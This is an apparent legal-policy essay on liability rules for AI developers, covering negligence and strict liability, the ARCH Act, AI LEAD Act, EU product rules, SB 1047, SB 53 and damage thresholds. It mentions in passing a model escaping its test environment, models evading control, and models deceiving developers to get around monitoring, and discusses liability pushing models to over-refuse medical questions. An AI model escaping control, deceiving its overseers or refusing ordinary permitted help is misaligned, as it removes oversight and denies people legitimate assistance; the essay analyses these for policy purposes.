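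He also rejects the opposite extreme, that developers should never be liable for misuse. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng comes close to this view when he argues that liability should attach to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan leaves the exact boundary to the courts. The hospital case seems closer to the anthrax than to the programming tutor, because the developer had a specific warning about a specific danger. But the general public has no everyday use for anthrax, whereas a model that can find flaws in software can also help people fix them.

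The families would also have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths. If the developer had skipped its tests, for example, they would need to prove that testing would have changed what it released. Weil argues that this can be too hard to prove when nobody can trace how a model works inside.

Courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard. The sailor had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The court awarded full damages, although no one could prove that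 a search would have saved him.

Under strict liability, the families would not have to trace the deaths to a particular failure by the developer, but they would still have to prove that its model made the attack possible. Ramakrishnan speculates that judges might even become stricter about causation if they could no longer consider carelessness.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability is the usual rule for a small group of activities that courts call abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. The neighbour must pay even after taking reasonable precautions, because these activities are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Weil told AXRP that a judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity qualifies. If several companies built and adapted a model,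 a court would consider separately whether each company's part was abnormally dangerous. Companies whose work qualified would be strictly liable, and ordinary negligence would apply to the rest.

The most recent Restatement sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Weil considers the second condition clearly met for now, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. He expects disagreement over the first. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, bases part of her case on developers' admissions that they do not know what good or harm their technology can do.

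Weil's main argument starts from the premise that nobody knows how to make an advanced model safe, so a company can follow every accepted practice and still expose strangers to a large risk. Strict liability would shift that risk from the strangers, who bear it under negligence, to the company. The company would then have a reason to look for precautions that no court would know to require, such as a different design, better research into how models work, or waiting. Weil told AXRP that a laboratory that put the chance of human extinction at one in a million should wait six months if better tools for examining the model were on the way. He would add punitive damages to make companies take account of disasters for which no court could make them pay.

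He also helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In Weil's example, a user asks an AI system to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities and covers its tracks. To make the developer pay, the victims would have to prove only that a person who acted as the system did would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would not help the hospital families, because the attacker intended the harm.

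### Is a useful technology too useful for strict liability?

Courts may be unwilling to adopt Weil's broader rule. They usually apply strict liability to the person who uses a dangerous thing, and Ramakrishnan notes that they have generally refused to apply it to sellers. In a 1985 case about a gun manufacturer, Oregon's highest court held that strict liability requires the danger to come from the activity itself, not from improper use. A model that attacks hospitals on a criminal's orders seems similar to the gun, because the danger comes from misuse.

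The "common usage" condition may also become harder to meet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese models with downloadable weights would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest models within a year and a half. Weil can answer that few companies will train such models even if many people use them. But only a few companies transmit electricity, and the Restatement's commentary still treats electricity transmission as common usage because the service reaches almost everyone.

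Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts not to impose strict liability on a technology they see as useful. This is plausible, but usefulness is a less convincing reason to reject strict liability, since builders are strictly liable for damage from blasting, which is also useful. A legislature could also settle the matter by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous.

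The stronger argument about usefulness is that a strictly liable developer may withhold a worthwhile model because it cannot charge for some of the model's benefits. Ramakrishnan worries more about what developers train their models to refuse. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a common medicine may train its model to say nothing about doses. The same problem arises when a medical chatbot gives a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

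Weil would handle these benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change a developer's decision about any particular answer. A developer with a large grant still has a reason to refuse a request for code that a few users could turn into a weapon. Only a subsidy for that specific coding ability would help, and a government would need great expertise to administer thousands of such subsidies.

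A legislature could limit strict liability to dangerous abilities, but it would have to define them. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack infrastructure on its own, one that can find flaws in complicated software, and one that can find flaws only in simple software. The important difference is how much harm each is likely to do, and negligence law already weighs that. A legislature can avoid having to define dangerous abilities by basing strict liability on the size of the harm that occurred. The medicine example then matters less, because one user's overdose is not a catastrophe.

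Ball's objection to holding developers liable for customers' crimes would remain, although in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* he grants that supporters of liability have a point in predicting a "race to the top" on safety. The best reply to his objection is that the threat of a lawsuit will not deter an unknown attacker, so if the developer need not consider the danger to patients, nobody in the transaction has a financial reason to do so. This supports holding the developer liable for some misuse, but a negligence rule can also do that.

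### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Very large harms create a further difficulty for strict liability, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three levels of safety work:

- basic work costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster;
- advanced work costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 percent chance;
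- comprehensive work costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1 percent chance.

Comprehensive work is best for society because it costs $150 million more than advanced work and prevents $800 million more in expected harm. The table shows the developer's spending plus its expected losses in court, in millions of dollars.

| Safety work | Strict liability | Negligence, if advanced work is enough | Negligence, if the court requires comprehensive work |
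|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The developer does only the basic work under strict liability, but moves up to the advanced level under negligence if doing so frees it from liability. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives developers better incentives when the harm could bankrupt them, and that it lets a company's lawyers argue for good safety practice as protection.

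His numbers only partly support his argument. If the court requires comprehensive work, the developer goes back to the basic level, because it will not spend another $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if the court requires less than society needs, and neither rule can replace the missing money.

### The ARCH Act

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures that would impose strict liability for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026.

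The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, so judges don't have to decide whether it is. A frontier developer must pay for catastrophic harm that its model causes, however careful it was and whatever it intended. It cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design. To qualify, the harm must reach a set number of deaths or injuries, exceed a set amount of property damage, or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure.

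This limit answers much, but not all, of Ramakrishnan's objection about medicine and diagnosis. The bill adds together the deaths that one developer's models cause over twelve months. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could exceed the limit through scattered mistakes, so its developer would again have an incentive to make it refuse medical questions. Counting only deaths from a single event would remove most of that incentive.

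The bill is less clear about criminal misuse. It rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously, but it has no rule for cases where a person deliberately misuses the model. The developer in the hospital case could still argue that the attacker, not the model, caused the deaths. A legislature that wants developers to be liable for such misuse should say so in the text.

The bill makes liability joint and several, so victims can collect full damages from any frontier developer in the "chain of development", which includes the company that trained the original model and any frontier developer that later made it more capable. A developer that pays can seek contributions from the others, and the court divides the cost according to how much each one's work caused the harm and how close it was to the harm in time and function. The bill excludes companies whose part was too remote for any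 reasonable person to consider it a legal cause.

A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has carried out or directed a very large training run and develops or controls a frontier model. A small firm that uses little computing power to remove a model's safeguards therefore doesn't qualify. The original developer may have to pay for that firm's deliberate act, and the bill gives it no right to recover the money from the firm.

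The bill exempts businesses that use or resell the model, companies that build it into their products, cloud providers, suppliers of data and tools, ordinary users and universities. The exemption does not cover parties in the same corporate group as a developer in the chain, at least where the group shares day-to-day control over AI work. A hospital that used the model to schedule appointments would not be liable under the bill. Other laws still apply to exempt parties, so victims could sue a careless reseller for negligence.

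This arrangement makes the defendant easy to identify and puts the cost on the company that knows most about the model. It also weakens everyone else's incentive to prevent harm. For example, a business that connects a model to hospital equipment may be the only one able to install a manual shut-off, but the bill gives it no new reason to do so.

The Future of Life Institute wants to stop frontier developers from using contracts to pass their liability to smaller companies that cannot test the model properly. Its bill cancels any contract term that requires anyone but another frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer, which means covering its liability. The bill also overrides user agreements that limit liability or force victims into arbitration.

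Read literally, the clause on indemnities would also cancel the developer's insurance, because an insurer promises to cover the developer's liability. That would be strange in a bill about losses that few companies could pay alone. The drafters probably did not intend it, and an exception for insurance would solve the problem.

The bill leaves all other claims in place, including negligence. Victims could therefore use it alongside the existing law.

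### Five years for released weights

Under the ARCH Act, a developer that releases weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of the release and results from any use of the weights or from any model that others derive from them. This clause would not cover harm by an attacker who waited six years to use a downloaded copy.

The general rule covers all catastrophic harm, but the clause on weights covers only harm that was reasonably foreseeable. A legislature would need to specify whether the clause replaces the general rule or applies alongside it. If it replaces the rule, a company that gives up control of its model faces a lighter standard than one that keeps it. If both apply, the five-year limit may not protect anyone.

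Critics of such rules argue that they could end open-weight release at the frontier. A company that hosts its own model can respond when it discovers a dangerous use, but a company that has released the weights can only wait for the period to end, and it may have earned little from the release. The public would also lose some of the benefits of open models. Ramakrishnan notes that independent researchers often need the weights to study how a model works, and that open models can reduce the market power of a few large companies. Open models can also help defenders, because once many models can attack computer systems, releasing one more may help people who repair software more than it helps criminals.

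Supporters can reply that the release is the developer's last chance to prevent the harm, so it is the right time to make the developer consider all the harm it could cause. The ARCH Act also reaches only the largest developers and exempts universities and small firms that build on those developers' work. These points justify extra caution before release, but they don't justify making a careful developer pay for every foreseeable disaster. An advantage of negligence is that a court can consider how much the release added to the danger. If three equally capable models were already available for download, a fourth might have added almost nothing.

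Negligence law could lead a developer that fears lawsuits to release its model's weights openly, even though open release is more dangerous. A hosted model can leave a record of what an attacker did, but a downloaded copy may leave the developer with none, which would make it harder for victims to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability creates the same incentive. Under negligence, a court can at least treat an unjustified open release as careless.

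### Product liability as a middle course

Product liability makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products. People often call it strict because victims do not always have to prove carelessness, but much of it resembles negligence. Courts commonly decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was available at a reasonable cost.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply this approach to AI systems across the country. It covers harm of any size, including financial and emotional harm. A victim could win in any of four ways:

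- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- It made a specific promise about the system, and the system did not live up to it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The first two are negligence standards. The fourth is strict, so the developer would pay for a dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care. For a design claim, the victim must normally identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court can sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself. For every claim, the victim must also show that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm. Because the bill mentions misuse, a criminal's involvement would not automatically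 end the claim.

Under the bill, a business or user that substantially modifies the system, or intentionally misuses it, would be liable as if it were the developer. Other businesses that deploy the system could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. This would help victims, but it could leave a small company owing damages that the developer could not pay. The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. It will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

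Ramakrishnan doubts that product law fits AI well enough to replace negligence. Product law normally applies only when a company sells or distributes a product, and there is no sale when a thief steals the weights or a model escapes during internal use. It might therefore not cover the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026. Product law also focuses on the design of the finished product, but an automated process finds a model's weights during training, so developers do not design each one. The failure that matters may lie outside the design, such as having too few staff watching for misuse or giving access to the wrong customer.

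The AI LEAD Act deals with part of this criticism by defining "design" to include the choice of training data, testing and even unexpected skills. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill for the states, goes further by declaring every frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether people could realistically stop it, how well the company protected the weights and watched for misuse, and how thorough and independent its tests were. If the developer failed to produce the required records, the court could assume the records would have hurt its case. Following regulations or industry practice would not be enough to avoid liability.

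Of the two model bills, the ARCH Act exempts businesses that deploy an AI model, while the product bill makes them jointly liable if the model was defective and they helped to cause the harm. Under the product bill, the developer is not liable if it proves that someone else changed the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen and that the change caused the harm. A developer cannot use this defence if it should have known that its release would let people remove the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute also worded the indemnity clause more carefully in this bill, so that it covers only companies that help to build, supply or deploy the model, not ordinary insurers.

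### Europe's new rules

The European Union has chosen product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury or certain kinds of property damage need not prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Member states must turn the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

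Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. A court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claim is probably sound but the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

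In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on carelessness. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European victims who cannot show a defect must therefore rely on ordinary national rules about fault.

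### The hospital case under each rule

The developer in the hospital case knew about the danger, so it is unusually easy to hold liable. The choice of rule would matter more if careful tests had missed the model's hacking ability, or if the attacker had downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards. The table assumes that the families can prove which model the attacker used.

| Rule | The developer knew and hosted the model | Careful tests missed the danger | The attacker removed safeguards from released weights |
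|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably a question for the jury | The families probably lose | Depends on whether the release was reasonable |
| ARCH Act | The developer pays, unless the crime breaks the causal link | Same result | Same, if the harm was foreseeable and came within five years |
| AI LEAD Act | Strong design claim if a safer alternative existed | Depends on whether the model was defective | Depends on whether the developer should have anticipated the change |
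| Institute's product bill | The test report is strong evidence of a defect | Good tests help the developer but do not guarantee that it wins | The developer remains responsible if it should have expected the change |
| EU directive | Depends on the safety that people were entitled to expect | The developer may argue that nobody could have found the danger | Exempt if the release was not commercial |

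The sixty deaths and the $900 million both fall below the ARCH Act's thresholds, but the attack would qualify as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the AI LEAD Act, the families could propose stricter identity checks or more reliable refusal of hacking requests as the safer design. A claim about warnings would help them little, because a warning would not have stopped the attacker.

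"Defect" is the hardest term in the product rules to apply. The model did exactly what its user asked, and its ability to find weaknesses in software is valuable to honest users. The families' better argument is that the defect was the lack of safeguards around that ability. If the hospitals were in Europe, the families could claim under the directive but the hospitals could not, because it compensates only natural persons. If a defect in the hospitals' own software let the attacker in, the maker of that software could be liable too.

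The choice facing a legislature is clearest when careful tests missed the danger. Under a negligence rule, the developer would owe the sixty families nothing because it had been careful. The ARCH Act would make it pay, which would give every other developer a reason to look for dangers that the accepted tests miss. Some would find better tests, while others would withhold useful models or release them where the law is more lenient.

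## How much harm should trigger special rules?

The ARCH Act makes a careful developer pay only when a disaster is large enough. Legislators define "large enough" with a damage threshold, which is the number of casualties or sum of money at which a special rule applies. Recent American texts mostly use 50 or 100 people and a billion dollars, but the consequences of reaching those thresholds differ greatly.

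### What the number is for

In the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, the threshold opens the door to strict liability, while existing law still governs smaller disasters.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses a harm threshold to define the risks that large frontier developers must manage. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. These developers must publish a plan for finding and reducing such risks, and must follow it. The duty applies before anyone is harmed, and it gives victims no new right to compensation.

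The current text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses nearly the same words. Illinois also set the threshold at 50 people in a July 2026 safety law, Capitol News Illinois reported. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want to apply the formula nationally through the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026).

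A second Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), uses a threshold to mark where protection from lawsuits begins. A developer that had published certain safety documents would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee in May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*).

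Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

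Raising the harm threshold can help or hurt developers, depending on the proposal. It would reduce their liability under the ARCH Act and leave officials with less power under Anthropic's draft. Under SB 3444, developers would lose their protection from liability in more cases.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports a complaint that the draft bill lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. The complaint is weak if the threshold only triggers extra liability, since ordinary law still covers smaller harms. It is stronger if the threshold also determines when officials can block a model, because they could not use the new power to prevent an expected forty deaths if that number fell below the threshold. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous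 release.

The table compares these texts with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

| Text | Status | People | Money | Which losses count together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Includes a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
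| SB 53, California | Law | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| RAISE Act, New York | Law | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| SB 3444, Illinois | In committee | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No rule |
| ARCH Act | Model bill for states | At least 100 dead, or at least 500 injured or ill | More than $1 billion | Twelve months |
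| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Concerns an imminent risk, not past losses |

The ARCH Act also covers "significant disruption of critical infrastructure", with no minimum for victims or dollar losses. Its casualty thresholds are high, but an attack that cut off a city's water for two days could qualify even if nobody died.

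Most of the other texts count a harm only if it happens in a particular way, however many victims there are. California's SB 53 covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that escape control, and models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Sixty deaths from a chatbot's bad medical advice would exceed the law's threshold for deaths but would not fit any of these categories.

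### SB 1047 and the $500 million misunderstanding

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, better known as SB 1047, in February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times before the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. It mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power.

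Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill would have banned any release that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required a yearly outside audit.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting largely on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

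The final text of *SB 1047* let the attorney general sue over any "violation of this chapter" and seek damages and court orders. Some news coverage wrongly told readers that developers would be liable if their models caused mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, and people who had studied the bill disagreed about this. If a violation caused a death, an injury or property damage of any size, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power that trained the model, or 30 percent for later violations. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing power therefore risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

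The $500 million figure helped define the disasters that developers had to take care to prevent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an early version of the bill, described it as requiring safeguards against critical harms.

Contrary to the popular account, the bill penalized a developer only if it had violated the bill, and the harm did not have to reach $500 million. Suppose a developer skipped the required assessment, and its model then helped an attacker shut down a clinic, where one patient died. The state could have sought a penalty if the violation caused the death, although the harm was far below $500 million. The developer might have argued that a safeguard against mass casualties had nothing to do with a single death, and a court would have had to decide. Now suppose another developer followed every rule and took reasonable care, but its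 model still caused $2 billion of damage. That developer would have owed nothing under the bill. In both cases, the victims could still have brought ordinary tort claims.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He also criticised the bill for selecting models by size and cost, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and for ignoring whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting. None of these objections concerned the $500 million figure.

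The governor then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. SB 53 relies on transparency instead of a ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft set the threshold at more than 100 people and counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law widened its reach by lowering the threshold to more than 50 people, but narrowed it by counting only single incidents. The draft also covered models that assist in a cyberattack, while the final law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

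### What a threshold protects

A harm threshold leaves ordinary disputes, such as those over a mistaken diagnosis or faulty software, to ordinary law, since courts already know how to handle them. It also gives safety staff a manageable task, because they can test whether a model helps people build biological weapons but cannot write a disaster plan for every wrong answer it might give. When several states define the threshold the same way, a developer can prepare one plan for all of them.

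A threshold weakens deterrence more when more of the expected harm lies below it. Suppose a failure is equally likely to cause $500 million, $900 million or $1.5 billion of damage, an average of about $967 million. Strict liability that starts at $1 billion applies only to the largest case, so the developer pays $500 million on average, or 52 percent of the harm. If the largest case is $50 billion instead, the same rule covers about 97 percent of the harm. A high threshold therefore weakens deterrence only a little if the main danger is a few enormous disasters, but if it is many moderate ones, the threshold removes much of the incentive to prevent harm, and negligence law has to supply the rest.

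Supporters also say that thresholds spare small firms, which a damage threshold does only indirectly. It protects even large companies in minor cases, but not a small company whose model kills 200 people. Most of the protection for small firms comes from thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. SB 53 applies only to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years.

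The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may become dangerous enough to need further legislation. If that happens, a legislature could lower the computing threshold without changing the damage threshold.

### The problem with a sharp line

Under the ARCH Act's casualty test, families need not prove fault if 100 people die, but if 99 die, they must prove negligence or rely on another existing claim. The hundredth death does not make the developer's conduct worse, and no obvious principle determines where the threshold should be. California's legislature considered a threshold of 100 people, then chose 50 two months later, and its findings do not explain why.

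A sharp threshold also gives lawyers a reason to dispute a few deaths. Suppose 101 patients die in an attack that does not meet any of the Act's other tests. If the developer can show that two of them would have died anyway, all the other families lose their strict liability claims. The developer will therefore spend far more contesting those two deaths than the two families' losses would justify.

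The ARCH Act adds up deaths over twelve months, so the first victim's family may also be unsure whether it has a strict liability claim until 99 more people have died. The family would usually find out in time to sue, because the bill gives people six years from the date when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it.

Under SB 3444, a developer that qualifies for protection could owe $990 million for a disaster that did $990 million of damage, but would owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. As losses approach $1 billion, the developer has less financial reason to contain them and may even gain from letting them grow. This is a good reason not to base protection on the size of the harm alone.

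The ARCH Act's cliff is less steep because negligence law still applies below the threshold. A legislature could reduce it further by applying strict liability only to the damage above $1 billion. In a disaster that cost $1.01 billion, the defendant would then be strictly liable for $10 million instead of the full amount. But victims would have to share that $10 million unless they could prove fault, and the method makes little sense for deaths, because it would give a strict liability claim to the hundredth victim's family but not to the first 99.

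Inflation gradually lowers the real value of a damage threshold set in dollars. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, an unadjusted threshold of $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold for inflation every year. The FRONTIER Act allows an official to raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not those for damage.

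### Near misses

Suppose someone uses a model to attack a region's hospitals, but a technician restores the systems within minutes and nobody dies. The developer took the same risk as if hundreds had died, but a liability rule with a high harm threshold does not make it pay. Ordinary tort law has this weakness too, because a plaintiff must show an injury. A threshold extends the problem to attacks that could have killed hundreds but by chance killed only a few.

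Reporting rules with a lower trigger can bring such events to officials' attention. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. A single injury counts if it results from the theft of a model's weights or from a loss of control over the model. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is injured.

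Both states' lists leave out some serious warnings, such as the theft of a model's weights by someone who has not yet hurt anyone with them. California's July 2025 draft included such thefts. The FRONTIER Act does too, and it also counts a loss of control that injures nobody. *SB 1047* would have required reports within 72 hours of incidents, such as the escape of a model's weights, that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

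The difference matters for events like the OpenAI model's escape in July 2026. If nobody suffered a physical injury, California's rule on loss of control would not require a report, though its rule on deception might. The FRONTIER Act would require one for the loss of control alone. A high threshold for strict liability is easier to defend when officials also learn about near misses.

### Harms that are hard to count

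The billion-dollar tests count property damage, but much of what people lose in a disaster isn't property. Even if the hospital attack had cost $1.1 billion, a developer could argue that much of that was overtime pay and lost income, and that the property damage was well below $1 billion.

California and New York count both tangible and intangible property, which may help the owner of destroyed data. The New York State Senate's text and the FRONTIER Act exclude falls in share value. This is sensible, because a listed company's value can drop by billions of dollars after a minor hack and recover within weeks. But none of these rules assigns a dollar value to the exposure of millions of medical records or to people's loss of trust in an election.

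SB 1047's category of other grave harms could have covered some of these cases, but developers would not have known exactly which harms it included, and a court might have had to settle the question only after the harm had occurred. A list of specific additional harms, such as the theft of a given number of medical records, would be clearer but would miss any harms the drafters did not foresee.

If a popular chatbot made fatal mistakes in many places, the ARCH Act would count them together, while California, New York and the FRONTIER Act would not. Families would still have to prove which deaths the chatbot caused, which could be hard if it raised the risk only slightly and the increase was visible only in statistics.

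### Sixty deaths and thirty hacks

The sixty deaths in the hospital case exceed the 50-person threshold in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, although the $900 million of losses is below their monetary threshold. However, the two state laws count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The attack might not qualify if the criminal chose each target and supervised each step, but it probably would if he gave the model one instruction and left it to work. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this distinction because it also covers assistance with a "cyber weapon" if that assistance is not publicly available.

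SB 1047 would have covered the attack if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it, since the damage exceeded $500 million. The ARCH Act would cover it only as a disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 3444 combines deaths with serious injuries, so the attack would meet its threshold only if at least 40 survivors were seriously injured. If fewer were, the families would benefit, because the developer could not claim the bill's protection.

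Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to act before the attack, when the developer had a test report showing strong hacking ability but perhaps no sign that anyone planned to use it. Sixty deaths would be enough harm to qualify, but the officials might struggle to show that the danger was imminent.

Suppose a criminal gang uses one frontier model to break into thirty companies and destroy $40 million of property at each. Nobody dies, and the damage totals $1.2 billion. Under a single-incident rule, each attack reaches only 4 percent of the billion-dollar threshold, so the attacks would not cross it unless a court treated them as one incident.

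The ARCH Act adds up the damage over any twelve months, and its property test requires a total of more than $1 billion. The first 25 hacks cause exactly $1 billion of damage, so the 26th meets the test. If all the attacks fell within one year, all thirty companies could claim under strict liability. But if the gang carried out two hacks a month for fifteen months, no twelve-month period would contain more than 24 hacks, or $960 million of damage, and the same losses would fail the test.

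SB 1047 would also have added up some of these losses if the thirty companies ran critical infrastructure and the attacks formed a "series". The 13th attack would then have brought the damage to $520 million. California's July 2025 draft of SB 53 might have treated all thirty attacks as one scheme, but the final law does not.

Adding up losses gives a developer a reason to act early. After five similar hacks, it can look for the gang's accounts and close them before the damage reaches a billion dollars. But the unrelated acts of thirty criminals could also push a very popular model over the threshold, even if each use carried little risk. To avoid this, a legislature could add up only losses with a common cause, such as the same attacker or the same flaw in the model's safeguards. The gang's thirty hacks would then count together however long they took.

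## Should only governments be able to sue?

A legislature that sets special rules for large disasters must also decide who may sue the developer. Some laws let only a public official sue, usually an attorney general. Others include a private right of action, which lets people and companies sue over a violation.

Letting only governments sue over violations of an AI law is different from barring people hurt by an AI system from suing at all, though people often confuse the two. In Illinois, victims cannot sue a developer for breaking the state's new AI law, but they can still sue for negligence or over a defective product, as they could before. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026) explains this, although its headline suggests that victims cannot sue at all.

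Suppose the sixty patients in the hospital case died in Illinois, and the developer had skipped a legally required audit. Only the attorney general could sue over the audit. The families could still sue for negligence over the deaths, and the skipped audit might help their case, because courts in many states accept the breach of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. A safety plan that the developer published and then ignored would also help.

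Ordinary negligence law applies to AI developers and users in California, according to a California Legislature analysis of a 2025 bill. If only the government can enforce a new statute, victims can still sue for negligence unless the legislature separately bars those claims, as Illinois's SB 3444 would for some developers.

### Three laws that only attorneys general can enforce

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) gives the text of its penalty section. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, if the developer:

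- fails to publish a required document or send it to officials;
- makes a forbidden statement, such as a misleading claim about catastrophic risk;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- does not follow its own safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act penalizes the same four things. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). The version the legislature first passed would have allowed $10 million and $30 million. The current text expressly rules out a private right of action, and it lets a developer argue that someone or something else was responsible for any harm.

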